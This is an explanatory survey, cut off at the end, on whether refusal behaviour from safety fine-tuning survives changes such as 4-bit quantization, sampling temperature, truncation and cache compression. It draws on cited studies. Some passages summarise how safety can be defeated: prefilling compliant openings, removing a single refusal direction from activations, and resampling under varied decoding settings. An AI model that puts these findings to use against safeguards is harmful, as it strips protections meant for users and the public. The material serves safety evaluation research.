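# Whether aligned behavior survives changes to the inference procedure after fine-tuning

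## What is an inference procedure, and what can change after fine-tuning?

Developers usually train language models and image generators in two stages. Pretraining fits a model to a very large body of text or images. Fine-tuning then adjusts it toward behavior that people want, such as refusing to help with a crime or drawing pictures that users prefer. The result is a file of numbers called weights. The inference procedure is the set of choices involved in producing a reply from those weights: how to pick each word, how many bits to use for each number, which software does the arithmetic, and whether to generate several replies and keep one. Aligned behavior is the behavior that safety or preference fine-tuning instilled. It is an open question how much of this behavior remains when someone changes the inference procedure but not the training.

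Suppose an evaluator loads a small chat model such as Qwen3-4B, which has four billion weights, at 16 bits per weight, or about 8 gigabytes. The evaluator sends it a list of harmful requests, always takes the most likely next word (greedy decoding), and finds that the model refuses nearly all of them. A user then downloads a copy that stores each weight in about 4.5 bits, a little over 2 gigabytes in total, and runs it on a laptop at a temperature of 0.7, which makes the choice of words partly random.

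Neither departure is unusual. According to Kaya (2026), in *Is 4-Bit Quantization More Than Noise to a Chat Model's Safety Behaviour?*, chat models on laptops and phones are mostly 4-bit copies; often a third party makes the copy with a single command, and nobody checks anything beyond its capability. Qwen, the developer, recommends the temperature of 0.7 for Qwen3-4B's ordinary chat mode, and in February 2026 it gave the same figure for general chat with the newer Qwen3.5-4B. For the mode in which Qwen3-4B reasons at length before it answers, Qwen warns against greedy decoding because it can cause endless repetition, so evaluators who use greedy decoding there are testing a setting that users have been told to avoid.

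### From scores to words

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary of some tens of thousands of entries. Given the text so far, the network computes one real number for each token, its logit. The softmax function turns the logits z into probabilities:

p(v) = exp(z_v) / Σ_u exp(z_u)

Adding a constant to every logit leaves the probabilities unchanged, so only the differences between logits matter. In *The Probabilistic Structure of Large Language Models*, Aboulalaâ (2026) emphasizes that the network outputs this whole distribution, not a single token. Getting a token takes two more operations: reshaping the distribution, then sampling from it. The sampled token is added to the text, and the network runs again.

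Greedy decoding picks the most probable token instead of sampling. Temperature sampling divides every logit by a number T before the softmax. At T = 1 the distribution is unchanged, a lower T concentrates it on the most probable tokens, and a higher T flattens it. As T approaches 0, temperature sampling approaches greedy decoding.

Two other common settings cut off the unlikely tokens and rescale the probabilities of the rest. Top-k keeps the k most probable tokens. Top-p, or nucleus sampling, keeps the smallest set of tokens whose probabilities add up to at least p, so it keeps fewer tokens when the probability is concentrated on a few. *The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration* (2019) introduced top-p to remove what it described as an unreliable tail. The tail matters because every step is another chance to sample from it. Aboulalaâ calculates that if implausible tokens hold 3% of the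 probability at each step, a 500-token reply is almost certain to contain at least one, and every later token is then conditioned on it.

A toy vocabulary shows how these settings interact. Ji, Tutunov and colleagues (2026), in *Decoding as Optimisation on the Probability Simplex*, use three tokens with scores of 3, 2 and 0. Suppose, for illustration, that the top token opens a refusal, the middle one opens a compliant answer, and the last is noise. The formula then gives these probabilities, in percent:

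| Setting | Refusal | Compliance | Noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy | 100 | 0 | 0 |
| T = 0.7 | 79.8 | 19.1 | 1.1 |
| T = 1 | 70.5 | 25.9 | 3.5 |
| T = 2 | 54.7 | 33.1 | 12.2 |
| T = 0.7, top-p 0.8 | 80.7 | 19.3 | 0 |
| T = 0.69, top-p 0.8 | 100 | 0 | 0 |

The refusal token leads by one logit, which is its margin. Greedy decoding would produce the same output if the margin were ten. By convention, software applies temperature first, then top-k, then top-p. The last two rows differ by only 0.01 in temperature, yet the compliant opening goes from about one draw in five to none, because the refusal token's probability has just passed the top-p threshold of 0.8 and top-p now keeps only that token. Real vocabularies are far larger, and one token does not determine a whole reply, but the example shows that decoding settings do not act independently.

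Users who never change these settings get their software's defaults. Ollama, a popular program for running models locally, defaults to temperature 0.8, top-k 40 and top-p 0.9, according to its *Modelfile Reference*. Researchers also use different settings. Kaya tested refusal with greedy decoding and cut replies off at 128 tokens, whereas *What Matters For Safety Alignment?* (2026) ran each open model at its developer's suggested settings, with temperatures from 0.6 to 1.1 among the examples it lists. The refusal rates in those two studies therefore come from different procedures as well as different models.

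### Fewer bits for weights and memory

Quantization stores numbers in fewer bits. The simplest method, round-to-nearest, places an evenly spaced grid between the smallest and largest values in a small group of weights. A 4-bit grid has 16 points and 15 gaps, so the spacing is (max − min) / 15. *TTQ* (2026) gives the general formula for q bits as (max − min) / (2^q − 1).

For example, a group with the four weights −0.30, −0.06, 0.11 and 0.45 has a range of 0.75 and a grid spacing of 0.05. Each weight moves to its nearest grid point, and the file stores only the point numbers 0, 5, 8 and 15. When the model runs, the software converts these back to −0.30, −0.05, 0.10 and 0.45, so two of the weights are off by 0.01. If the largest weight had been 1.20, the spacing would have doubled to 0.10 and the second weight would have come back as −0.10, an error of 0.04. One outlier widens the spacing for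 its whole group, so practical formats keep groups small. The default format in Kaya's experiments uses groups of 64 and takes 4.5 bits per weight, because each group also stores its own spacing and starting point.

Formats labeled "4-bit" differ in group size, in whether the grid must be symmetric around zero, and in which layers they leave at higher precision, so they produce different rounding errors. A build is one quantized copy, made with one method and one setting.

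Compression often lowers scores on ordinary benchmarks only slightly. In *Which Quantization Should I Use?*, Kurt (2026) compressed Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a 15-gibibyte chat model, into 13 builds. Q4_K_M, a widely used 4-bit format, cut the size by 69%, while the average over five benchmarks fell from 69.47 to 69.15. The most aggressive 3-bit build averaged 65.49, and its largest drop was about nine points, in multi-step arithmetic. The benchmarks cover mathematics, common sense, instruction following, knowledge and truthfulness. None of them measures refusal, so the 4-bit result is good evidence about capability but little evidence about safety training.

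Software can round a network's activations as well as its weights. Activations are the intermediate values the network computes as it processes text. They include vectors called keys and values, which each layer computes for every token and the attention mechanism reads at each new step. A KV cache stores these vectors so that they don't have to be recomputed. *KV²* (2026) points out that decoding from an uncompressed cache in principle gives the same output distribution as processing the full context again at every step, because the cache holds the exact keys and values.

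The KV cache grows in proportion to the length of the text, which creates pressure to compress it. *The KV Cache Is the New Memory Wall* (2026) calculates its size for Llama-3-70B. For each token, the cache holds two vectors for each of 8 key-value heads in each of 80 layers, with 128 numbers per vector and 2 bytes per number. The total is 327,680 bytes per token, or about 42 gigabytes for a conversation of 128,000 tokens. Serving software can shrink the cache by storing entries in fewer bits or by discarding some of them, but with either method the output distribution only approximates the original.

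### How a diffusion model makes an image

Most image generators work differently. A diffusion model is trained on images with varying amounts of random noise mixed in. It learns to estimate the noise, or equivalently the direction in which a noisy image becomes more like real data. To make an image, the software starts from pure noise and applies that estimate repeatedly, removing a little noise each time until a picture remains. The sampler is the algorithm that carries out these steps, including how far each one goes and whether to add fresh noise. Some samplers add none, so the starting noise determines the image. A lower step count makes generation faster but the approximation cruder. Flow models, which are closely related, also move from noise to data in steps.

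### What fine-tuning trains, and how to measure it

Supervised fine-tuning continues training with the pretraining objective on a chosen set of prompts and good replies, raising the probability of each reply token by token. In safety training, many of those replies are refusals.

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) begins with people comparing pairs of replies. Developers train a reward model r(x, y) to predict these preferences for a prompt x and a reply y. They then train the language model, written π, to earn high reward while staying close to a reference model π_ref, typically the one that supervised fine-tuning produced. Balashankar, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *InfAlign*, give the standard objective:

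maximize E[r(x, y)] − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref), with y drawn from π

The KL term measures how far π has moved from the reference, and β sets the price of moving. The optimum has a closed form:

π*(y | x) ∝ π_ref(y | x) · exp(r(x, y) / β)

An extra reward of β multiplies a reply's relative probability by e, about 2.7, but no finite penalty reduces a reply's probability to zero. In this idealized picture, RLHF makes harmful replies rarer without eliminating them, so a different sampling method may still produce them.

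Direct preference optimization (DPO) aims at the same optimum without a separate reward model. It trains on pairs of replies and raises the probability of the preferred reply relative to the rejected one, with the reference model as the baseline. Group relative policy optimization (GRPO) is a reinforcement learning method that samples several replies to one prompt, scores them, and makes those that score above the group's average more likely. Developers also apply versions of both methods to image models.

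Researchers measure refusal by sending a model harmful requests and counting how many it refuses. *HarmBench* (2024) standardized such tests and used them to compare 18 attack methods on 33 models. A model that refused everything would get a perfect score on this measure, so careful studies also report over-refusal, the refusal of harmless requests. The usual test is *XSTest* (2023), which has 250 safe prompts that sound sensitive and 200 unsafe ones for contrast. *When Safety Becomes An Outlier* (2026) ran it on a model that had learned a fixed refusal reply. The model refused 76.0% of the unsafe prompts and 9.2% of the safe ones.

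Measuring refusal requires a way to decide which replies count as refusals. Searching for stock phrases takes little compute but misses polite redirections, so most recent studies use another language model as a judge. These judges also make mistakes. For one of the three models in Kaya's study, the judge found harmful content in 21.1% of replies, compared with 38.3% by human labeling. The gap arose largely because many replies were cut off just as the model began to comply.

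The usual measures for preferences are the average score from a reward model and the win rate, which is how often a judge prefers the fine-tuned model's output to the original model's.

Two procedures can be compared by flips or by shifts. A flip is a change of label on a single prompt, such as from refusal to compliance, and a shift is the net change in the rate over all prompts. In one of Kaya's stress tests, an 8-bit build of Llama-3.2-3B flipped the label on 10.1% of prompts, but the flips mostly canceled out, and the harmful rate moved by only 1.2 percentage points, a difference compatible with zero. A study that counts flips can therefore describe the same build very differently from one that reports shifts.

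### What users receive

Training shapes a distribution π over complete replies, but users receive replies from T(π), where T is the inference procedure. This notation follows Balashankar and colleagues, who treat a procedure as a map from one distribution over outputs to another. (A bare T with a number, as in T = 0.7, is still a temperature.) If the procedure samples each token from the softmax at temperature 1, without truncation or any rounding beyond that of training, then T(π) = π. The RLHF objective above scores samples from π, but an evaluation measures T(π) for whichever T the evaluator ran.

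T(π) is a simplification, because quantization acts on the weights, and two different sets of weights can define the same π. For example, scaling up the numbers in one layer and scaling down those in the next can leave π unchanged. Rounding could then damage the two sets differently. *From Decoding to Meta-Generation* (Welleck, Bertsch and colleagues, 2024), a survey of generation methods, avoids this problem by making the output distribution depend on the prompt, the model's parameters and the settings together. T(π) is shorthand for that fuller version.

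Changes to T differ in what they are supposed to do to π, and that affects how to read a change in refusal.

**Exact changes** are meant to save time without changing the model's output distribution. In speculative decoding, a small draft model proposes several tokens and the large target model accepts or rejects them. With the standard rejection rule, the output follows the target model's distribution exactly, but *Speculative Decoding at Temperature Zero* (2026) notes that a looser rule, typical acceptance, gives up some of that fidelity for speed. Whether speculative decoding is exact therefore depends on its settings. Users may be running it without having chosen it, since Ollama proposes up to four draft tokens per step by default when a separate draft model is available. Batching, in which a server processes many users' prompts together, is also exact in theory, but computers round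 each sum, so the order of additions can alter the last digits. If refusal behavior shifts after an exact change, the cause is probably a bug or rounding.

**Approximations** include quantized weights, compressed caches and rounded activations. People who use them accept some error and hope it does no harm. No one can tell from theory alone whether the error harms refusal.

**Deliberate changes** would alter the distribution even on a computer that made no errors. They include changes to temperature and truncation, as well as best-of-N, which draws N replies and keeps the one that a reward model scores highest. Worst-of-N keeps the lowest-scoring reply instead, and models an attacker who retries until something harmful appears. Such changes can shift refusal rates without any malfunction, because the replies were already possible under π.

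The laptop user in the opening example made an approximation (4-bit weights) and a deliberate change (sampling at temperature 0.7) at once. If the user's copy refuses less than the evaluator reported, we can't tell from this comparison which of the two is responsible. To separate their effects, someone would also have to run the 4-bit copy with greedy decoding and the 16-bit original at temperature 0.7.

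Changes of diffusion sampler are harder to classify. For a pretrained model, the standard samplers produce the same distribution of images if the noise estimates are accurate and there are enough steps, so swapping one for another counts as an exact change. With few steps, the swap is an approximation. After preference fine-tuning, the samplers may produce different distributions even with many steps, because the training may have rewarded images from one particular sampler.

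## Why might behavior learned under one procedure fail under another?

The RLHF objective contains no term for the temperature, rounding or software used later, so training alone gives no assurance that aligned behavior will carry over to T(π). It may still carry over, depending on how strongly the model favors refusal on a given request and how widely the refusal is spread across the reply and the network.

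### What the objective leaves open

Consider a harmful request with only two possible replies, a refusal and a compliant answer. Dividing the formula for π* for one reply by the formula for the other, and taking logarithms, gives

log [π*(refuse) / π*(comply)] = log [π_ref(refuse) / π_ref(comply)] + [r(refuse) − r(comply)] / β

At the optimum under the KL penalty, training adds the reward gap between refusing and complying, divided by β, to the reference model's log-odds of refusing. If the gap is 2.94β, a request that the reference model refused half the time ends up at 95% refusal, and one that it refused 7.3% of the time ends up at 60%.

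Refusal rates of 95% and 60% at temperature 1 both become 100% under greedy decoding. At temperature 2, they fall to 81% and 55% if a single token determines whether the model refuses. No step of training tests whether T(π*), the policy produced by applying inference procedure T to the trained policy π*, earns a high reward. Balashankar and colleagues address this by including T in the training objective.

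RLHF also can't teach everything its objective covers. Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, point out that once a model reliably opens with a refusal, replies with a compliant opening almost never come up in training, so training barely penalizes what the model would write after one. The exact optimum would cover this case, since the formula for π* applies to every reply, including one that starts to comply and then refuses. But if compliant openings have a probability of one in a thousand, whatever follows them accounts for only a thousandth of the expected reward, and in a run that samples eight replies per prompt, such an opening would appear on fewer than 1% of prompts. Supervised fine-tuning has the same problem, because people who write example replies don't naturally write a refusal that begins halfway through a harmful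 answer. An inference procedure that makes compliant openings more common will therefore make the model more often continue from text where safety training had little effect on what it writes next.

### Small errors and close decisions

Rounding and other approximations disturb the logits. Let m be the margin by which refusal leads compliance, and suppose the procedure adds an error to m that follows a normal distribution with mean zero and standard deviation σ. The preferred choice changes when the error outweighs the lead:

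P(flip) = Φ(−|m| / σ)

Here Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below z. A refusal with probability 95% leads by ln(0.95 / 0.05) = 2.94 logits and, with σ = 1, flips 0.16% of the time. With the same σ, a refusal with probability 60% leads by 0.41 logits and flips 34% of the time. The table gives the flip probability, in percent, for other values of σ.

| σ | Refusal at 99.9% | Refusal at 95% | Refusal at 60% |
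|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | under 0.01 | under 0.01 | 21 |
| 1 | under 0.01 | 0.16 | 34 |
| 2 | 0.03 | 7.1 | 42 |
| 4 | 4.2 | 23 | 46 |

Doubling σ from 1 to 2 makes the 95% refusal more than forty times as likely to flip, but barely changes the chance of flipping for the one that was already near 50%. A test of only plainly harmful requests could therefore fail to detect an error that changes many borderline decisions.

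Shewale, Kumar and Yadav (2026), in *The Vulnerability Window*, tested the formula on reward models, where the margin is the difference between the scores of two replies. They estimated σ on half of the comparisons in a benchmark and predicted the flip rate on the other half. Across 30 combinations of model and 4-bit format, between 89% and 100% of the flips occurred on comparisons with a margin below 2σ. The formula overestimated the total number of flips in all 30, typically by 20 to 45%. Larger models had fewer flips mainly because fewer of their comparisons had small margins. The share with a margin below 2σ fell from 24.9% in a model with 0.6 billion weights to 7.0% in one with 8 billion.

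Near ties also behave as the formula implies. *Quantizing Diffusion LLMs under Parallel Decoding* (2026) examined two language models that fill in many words at once, with their weights and activations rounded to 4 bits. It reports that 47% of word choices with a margin below 0.1 flipped in one model and 51% in the other.

Even errors with no preferred direction can lower a model's accuracy if it starts out mostly right, because it has more right decisions to flip than wrong ones. Sometimes the flips nearly cancel, as in one of the reward models that Shewale and colleagues tested, where 4-bit rounding changed 119 of 2,985 decisions, 60 for the worse and 59 for the better, and accuracy moved by 0.03 points. In their smallest model, under a cruder format, 258 decisions got worse and 110 got better. About 30% of the wrong decisions flipped, against 10% of the right ones, but the model had started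 out right on 87.5% of comparisons, so more right decisions flipped overall. Similarly, when a model refuses almost every request in a harmful set, undirected noise can lower the refusal rate but has almost no room to raise it.

The formula is less accurate for models that more closely resemble chat models. When Shewale and colleagues asked chat models to name the better of two replies, and computed the margin from the logits of the two verdicts, the formula underestimated the flip rate in two of six settings. For Qwen2.5-3B under one format, it predicted a rate of 23.6%, but the actual rate was 37.6%. This happened because many flips occurred at margins of three to five σ, where almost none would be expected under a normal distribution.

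Refusal seems to follow this pattern. Razan and Shivam (2026), in *A First-Order Theory of Decision Flips Under Post-Training Quantization*, compared real 4-bit rounding with random weight noise, looking at the margin of the reply's first token. Kaya reports that the noise model predicted too few flips, but that the refusals that broke were those with the smallest margins in the full-precision model. Margins are therefore better for predicting which refusals will break than how many.

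One likely reason is that σ varies from prompt to prompt. *Why Do Some Inputs Break Low-Bit LLM Quantization?* (Chang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) compares the errors of different 3-bit and 4-bit quantization methods on the same texts, in models with 7 to 70 billion weights. The errors had an average correlation of 0.82 across 50 pairs of methods. Some inputs evidently produce large errors under almost any method, and a single σ for all prompts doesn't account for them.

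Wu, Dhiman and Koshiyama (2026), in *Which Decisions Low-Bit Quantization Breaks, and How to Predict Them*, disagree with the noise model more fundamentally. In sixteen language models, they found that quantization mostly shrinks margins, roughly as m′ = c·m + b with c usually below 1, and that it affects some kinds of decision more than others. Unlike noise, shrinkage alone never changes the sign of a margin, so greedy decoding still picks the same token. In a choice between two tokens, multiplying the margin by c is the same as raising the temperature to 1/c. With c = 0.8, equivalent to T = 1.25, a 95% chance of refusal falls to 91%. The offset b is more worrying because it shifts every margin in the same direction. With c = 0.8 and b = −0.5, a 95% chance of refusal falls to 86%, and a 60% chance falls to 46%, so greedy decoding no longer refuses.

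It is unclear how general the shrinkage is. Khan and Tiwari (2026), in *Sirius-Tiamat*, looked for it in a much smaller model, with 421 million weights, that reads a question and picks one of several named options. They found an offset, with noise that grew as they compressed the model further, but no shrinkage. Shewale and colleagues found that margins shrank in reward models, but accounting for this did not improve their predictions. In each of these studies, the original margin identifies the decisions at risk. When a decision that flipped in Khan and Tiwari's 4-bit builds was paired with one that survived, the flipped decision had the smaller original margin 91% of the time.

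The margin account has some practical use because a model's uncertainty at full precision is easy to measure. Hua, Lotfi and Chen (2026), in *Uncertainty Drives Social Bias Changes in Quantized Large Language Models*, found that uncertain answers were 3 to 11 times as likely to change as confident ones. A model's occasional mistakes at full precision also help predict its failures after quantization. *Flat Score, Amplified Failures* (2026) found that quantized agents, models that call software tools to carry out tasks, more often called tools that did not exist, but only 0.18% of the failures were of a kind the full-precision models had not already produced.

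The same reasoning can predict that refusal will hold. In the models that *QuantiBias* (2026) tested, refusal stayed intact as the number of bits fell, while stereotypes in open-ended answers got worse. The paper proposes that refusal has a wide margin because safety training targets it directly, while avoiding stereotypes in free text has a narrow one because it was never a direct target. Even if the margin is wide for plainly harmful requests, it may not be for requests in a gray area or those worded to get past the training.

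### Dependence on the first few tokens

Changing the outcome of a close decision does more damage when the rest of the reply depends on it. A model usually decides whether to refuse at the start of its reply. Qi and colleagues sent 330 harmful requests to Llama-2-7B-Chat, which began 96.1% of its replies with one of two stock phrases. A Gemma model began 96.7% of its replies with a single phrase.

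They then supplied the opening words of a refusal to the base versions of similar models, which had no safety training. With the most effective opening, the share of requests that received harmful replies fell from 68.6% to 2.1% for the Llama-2 base model and from 85.4% to 1.0% for the Gemma base model. Pretraining had already made these models likely to continue a refusal once it had begun, so safety training could achieve nearly all of its effect by making the opening words more likely.

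Qi and colleagues measured the KL divergence between the next-token distributions of each aligned model and its base version at each position in a set of harmful answers. The divergence was large for the first few tokens and much smaller afterward, a pattern they call shallow safety alignment. When they supplied the opening tokens of a harmful answer, the rate at which the aligned model produced harmful content rose from near zero to over 50%.

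The depth of a model's alignment affects how often a compliant opening leads to a harmful reply. Suppose a model has a 5% chance of opening with compliance. If it can't turn back later, 5% of its replies are harmful. If it instead has a 5% chance of turning back at each of the next 50 tokens, the chance that it never does is 0.95^50, or about 8%, so only 0.4% of its replies continue as harmful answers. A shallowly aligned model can't recover this way, so any procedure that disturbs the opening affects the whole reply. Qi and colleagues use this to explain why sampling repeatedly under varied decoding settings can produce harmful replies from a model that refuses by default.

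Evidence from a different kind of change fits their explanation. Mixture-of-experts models contain many subnetworks, called experts, and run only a few of them for each token. Serving software can save computation by running even fewer. *SafeStart* (2026) did this to a Qwen1.5 model, using prompts written to suppress refusal, and examined 101 cases in which the safety label flipped. In 92 of them, the reply differed from the original model's at the first token. When the label stayed the same, the replies diverged later, after a median of 10 tokens. The pattern was weaker in DeepSeek-V2-Lite, where 41 of the 63 replies with flipped labels differed at the first token and 57 differed within the first eight.

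Alignment may be shallow in what a model writes but not in its internal state. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) inserted the markers that normally open the assistant's turn at various points inside harmful and harmless replies, and read the network's activations there. Harmful and harmless replies became easier to tell apart the later the markers appeared. The activations still carry the information that the content is harmful, but ordinary generation makes little use of it. Training that deepens alignment is meant to make generation use this information more.

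### Dependence on one direction

Refusal also appears to be concentrated inside the network. The activations at each layer form a vector, often several thousand numbers long. In *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024) subtracted the average vector for harmless requests from the average for harmful ones. In each of 13 chat models, with 1.8 to 72 billion weights, one such difference vector controlled refusal. Removing the activations' component along it stopped the models from refusing harmful requests, and adding it made them refuse harmless ones, including a request to list the health benefits of yoga.

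Removal raised the share of harmful requests from a HarmBench set that succeeded with Qwen 7B from 7.0% to 79.2%. With Llama-2 7B, the share rose from zero to 22.6% with the developer's default system prompt and reached 79.9% without it.

*Alignment Collapse Under KV Cache Quantization* (2026) models refusal as a threshold on the activation vector h. The model refuses when the margin, w·h − θ, is positive, for some direction w and threshold θ. In this model, an error in h changes the margin only through its component along w. If h has 4,096 entries, a random error typically has about 1/64 of its length along any given direction, since 64 is the square root of 4,096. An error of the same length that points straight along w therefore changes the margin about 64 times as much.

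Dependence on one direction makes refusal easy to remove for anyone who can edit the network, and it would make refusal vulnerable to a rounding error that happened to line up with w. Most random errors, however, would largely miss a single direction. Only measurement can settle whether ordinary quantization errors line up with it, and the measurements so far are ambiguous. Kaya tracked how far 15 altered copies of Qwen2.5-3B moved along the refusal direction and found no significant correlation with how often they complied. Several moved nearly as far as the default 4-bit build without becoming more compliant. Among 14 copies of Llama-3.2-3B, the correlation was −0.54, at the edge of significance, but the copy whose behavior changed most had moved the opposite way from what its behavior would suggest.

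Describing refusal as a single direction is a simplification. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) computed separate directions for 11 kinds of refusal and found them geometrically distinct, although adding any of them had much the same effect on behavior. *Minionese* (2026) reviews other work reporting that families of directions can control refusal, and that recognizing harm is separable from refusing. The more mechanisms a model has for refusing, the less an error along any single direction should matter.

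In reasoning models, the two kinds of concentration may coincide. *First Token Matters* (2026) tracked the component of the activations along a refusal direction in two models that reason before they answer. On harmful requests, this component fell around the first generated token, as the reasoning began. One of the models showed a similar drop on harmless requests, so the drop is not specific to harmful ones.

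### How much disturbance refusal can take

Direct tests with random noise give some support to the worry that refusal is fragile. Shahani, Eskandari Miandoab and Scheutz (2025) found in *Noise Injection Systemically Degrades Large Language Model Safety Guardrails* that adding noise to chat models' activations weakened their safety behavior. As Kaya notes, they did not match the noise to the error of any real quantizer, so the result can't be used to predict how 4-bit copies will behave.

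Liu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Aligned but Fragile*, found that noise in either weights or activations weakened safety, and suggest that training may leave a model close to a sharp boundary between refusal and compliance. They define a robustness gap, the average increase in the safety loss f when random noise v of scale ρ disturbs the weights θ:

Rob_ρ(θ) = E[f(θ + ρv)] − f(θ)

Ordinary training lowers f(θ) but does not control this gap, so Liu and colleagues continue training on the noisy average. Under their definition, fragility depends on the scale ρ, so a model can have a negligible gap at one value of ρ and a severe one at another.

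In *Navigating the Safety Landscape*, Peng, Chen and colleagues (2024) measured that dependence and got a more reassuring result. They took four open chat models with 7 or 8 billion weights, moved the weights in random directions by up to half of each layer's norm, and counted refusals on 80 harmful requests. Refusal stayed at its original level close to the original weights, but collapsed in roughly a single step further out. Scores on capability tests peaked at the original weights and declined gradually in every direction. Peng and colleagues call the region where refusal holds steady a safety basin. Its width varied between models, and larger models had wider basins.

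*Unveiling the Basin-Like Loss Landscape in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that Qwen2.5-7B kept an average safety score of at least 0.9 under normally distributed noise with a standard deviation of 0.003 on the weights. If the weights are normally distributed, 4-bit rounding in groups of 64 changes them by roughly 9% of a layer's norm. That is well inside the range Peng and colleagues scanned, but whether it falls inside the basin depends on the model.

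A basin is compatible with the margin account. In the table above, a refusal at 99.9% is almost unaffected until σ reaches 2. The requests in the basin experiments were similarly easy to refuse. The four unmodified models failed to refuse only 0.19% to 2.5% of the full set of 520. By contrast, Peng and colleagues found that small weight changes sharply reduced the success of jailbreak prompts that had worked on the original model. Those prompts had presumably pushed the model only just past the boundary, so a small disturbance often restored the refusal.

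The larger reservation is that a basin describes the effect of random errors, while the rounding error in a given 4-bit build is the same for every user. Kaya's random perturbations, matched in size to 4-bit rounding, had almost no effect on refusal on average, as a basin would imply, but the real rounding error shifted behavior in two of three models.

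## Does changing the temperature or the sampling rule change what a model refuses?

Temperature adds no error to the logits. It divides them all by the same number, so if a single token decides between refusing and complying, the effect follows from the margin m by which refusal leads:

P(refuse at T) = 1 / (1 + exp(−m / T))

A model that refuses a prompt 95% of the time at T = 1 refuses it 98.5% of the time at T = 0.7, 87.7% at T = 1.5, and always under greedy decoding. If it refuses a prompt only 40% of the time at T = 1, it is more likely to comply than refuse, so lowering the temperature reduces refusals. The refusal rate falls to 35.9% at T = 0.7 and to zero under greedy decoding. Raising the temperature moves both refusal rates toward 50%.

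These opposite movements can cancel in an average. Suppose a test has 80 prompts of the first kind and 10 of the second. Greedy decoding gives 80 refusals. A run at T = 1 also gives 80 on average, 76 from the first group and 4 from the second, but about eight prompts have switched between refusal and compliance. If the evaluator repeats the run at T = 1 five times, about 27 of the 90 prompts will get a mixture of refusals and compliant answers, which the average refusal rate does not show.

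### Temperature acts on tokens, not on replies

Real replies have many tokens, and software applies the temperature to each one separately. Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment*, contrast this with a temperature that acts on whole replies:

token level: π_T(y | x) = Π_i [ π(y_i | x, y_1 … y_{i−1})^(1/T) / Z_i ]

sequence level: π_T(y | x) = π(y | x)^(1/T) / Z

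Applying temperature to each token can change which of two replies is more probable, because the normalizing constant Z_i at each step depends on the tokens chosen so far. A sequence-level temperature always keeps replies in the same order of probability, since it uses a single constant Z for every reply.

For example, suppose that at T = 1, 60% of a model's replies start with the same compliant opening and then split into ten equally likely wordings, while the other 40% are one fixed refusal. The refusal is the most likely whole reply, at 40% against 6% for each compliant one. Greedy decoding never refuses, because it picks the most likely first token, which begins the compliant opening. The table gives the percentage of replies that are refusals.

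| Temperature | Token level | Sequence level |
|---|---|---|
| Approaching 0 | 0 | 100 |
| 0.5 | 30.8 | 81.6 |
| 1 | 40.0 | 40.0 |
| 2 | 44.9 | 20.5 |

Token-level and sequence-level temperature move refusal in opposite directions. Ordinary software offers only token-level temperature, because sequence-level temperature requires a normalizing constant, Z, that sums over every possible reply. Slocum and colleagues train the model to produce the sequence-level effect by separately weighting the part of the KL term that rewards varied replies and the part that keeps the model near the reference model.

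Refusals tend to be more uniform than answers. Howard, Su and colleagues (2026) report in *Refusal-Gated Decoding* that 87 of 91 greedy refusals from Qwen2.5-7B on one set of harmful requests opened with the same few words. This uniformity can make refusal more likely under greedy decoding if the compliant replies already differ at the first token. If three compliant openings have a probability of 20% each and the refusal opening has 40%, greedy decoding always refuses, but sampling refuses only 40% of the time at T = 1 and 47% at T = 0.7. An evaluator who tests this prompt with greedy decoding will record a refusal that fewer than half of the users at either temperature would get.

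### Cutting off the unlikely tokens

Truncation can remove much of the randomness that temperature adds. Ollama's defaults are temperature 0.8 and top-p 0.9. When a model is choosing between one refusal token and one compliance token, these settings turn a refusal probability of at least 85.3% at T = 1 into certain refusal. The temperature raises the refusal token's probability to at least 90%, and top-p then removes the compliance token. By the same arithmetic, a refusal probability below 14.7% becomes certain compliance.

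Top-k has no such threshold, because it keeps the k most likely tokens however improbable they are. In *Toward Principled LLM Safety Testing*, Lin, Suri and colleagues (2026) searched for harmful replies that a model could produce under given decoding settings, and found them for far more prompts under top-k than under top-p. Because they looked for any harmful reply that was possible, their result is only weak evidence of how often an ordinary user would get one.

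### How often do answers change?

*The Instability of Safety* (Larsen, 2026) reports the most detailed measurements. Larsen sent 876 harmful prompts to four chat models with 7 to 12 billion weights each. Each model answered each prompt 20 times, with five random seeds at each of four temperatures, for a total of 70,080 replies. Top-p and top-k were off, so the replies probably varied more than they would under common default settings. Claude 3.5 Haiku labeled each reply as a refusal, partial compliance or compliance.

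Over the 20 runs, the percentage of prompts that received more than one label ranged from 18.4% for Gemma 3 12B to 27.7% for Qwen 3 8B. The next table gives the percentage whose label varied across the five seeds with the temperature held fixed.

| Temperature | Gemma 3 12B | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen 2.5 7B | Qwen 3 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.9 | 5.1 | 9.2 | 12.0 |
| 0.3 | 9.9 | 12.7 | 15.4 | 17.6 |
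| 0.7 | 11.3 | 17.2 | 20.1 | 18.6 |
| 1 | 12.6 | 23.6 | 22.8 | 18.4 |

The average over the four models rose from 7.8% at T = 0 to 19.4% at T = 1, but full compliance was lowest at T = 1, at 3.0% of replies. Larsen suspects that some replies at that temperature were too incoherent to count as help. Another possible reason, based on the arithmetic above, is that sampling also produces occasional refusals on prompts that the model would answer under greedy decoding.

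Some of the variation is between refusal and partial compliance (a hedged answer), which many people would consider a minor difference. When Larsen counted partial compliance as refusal, the average share of prompts whose labels varied across all 20 runs fell from 24.9% to 11.4%. Counting it as compliance instead lowered the share to 17.8%.

The variation is also concentrated in a few kinds of request. Larsen sorted the prompts by keyword and called a prompt unstable if fewer than 16 of its 20 replies shared a label. Of the 112 copyright requests, 89.3% were unstable, compared with 22% of 118 requests about hacking and none of 15 about self-harm. The models complied with the copyright requests 45.9% of the time, so they seem to have had no settled policy on reproducing copyrighted text. A test set with fewer copyright requests would presumably have given lower overall rates, so these rates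 are a poor guide to how a model handles plainly dangerous requests.

Larsen also tested how often a single reply from Llama 3.1 8B matched the majority label of five replies, this time with a larger Llama model as judge. It matched on 98.7% of prompts at T = 0, 92.8% at T = 0.7 and 90.3% at T = 1, so a test at ordinary sampling temperatures needs several replies per prompt. These figures somewhat overstate how well a single reply represents the model, because that reply is one of the five that determine the majority.

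### Why labels vary even at T = 0

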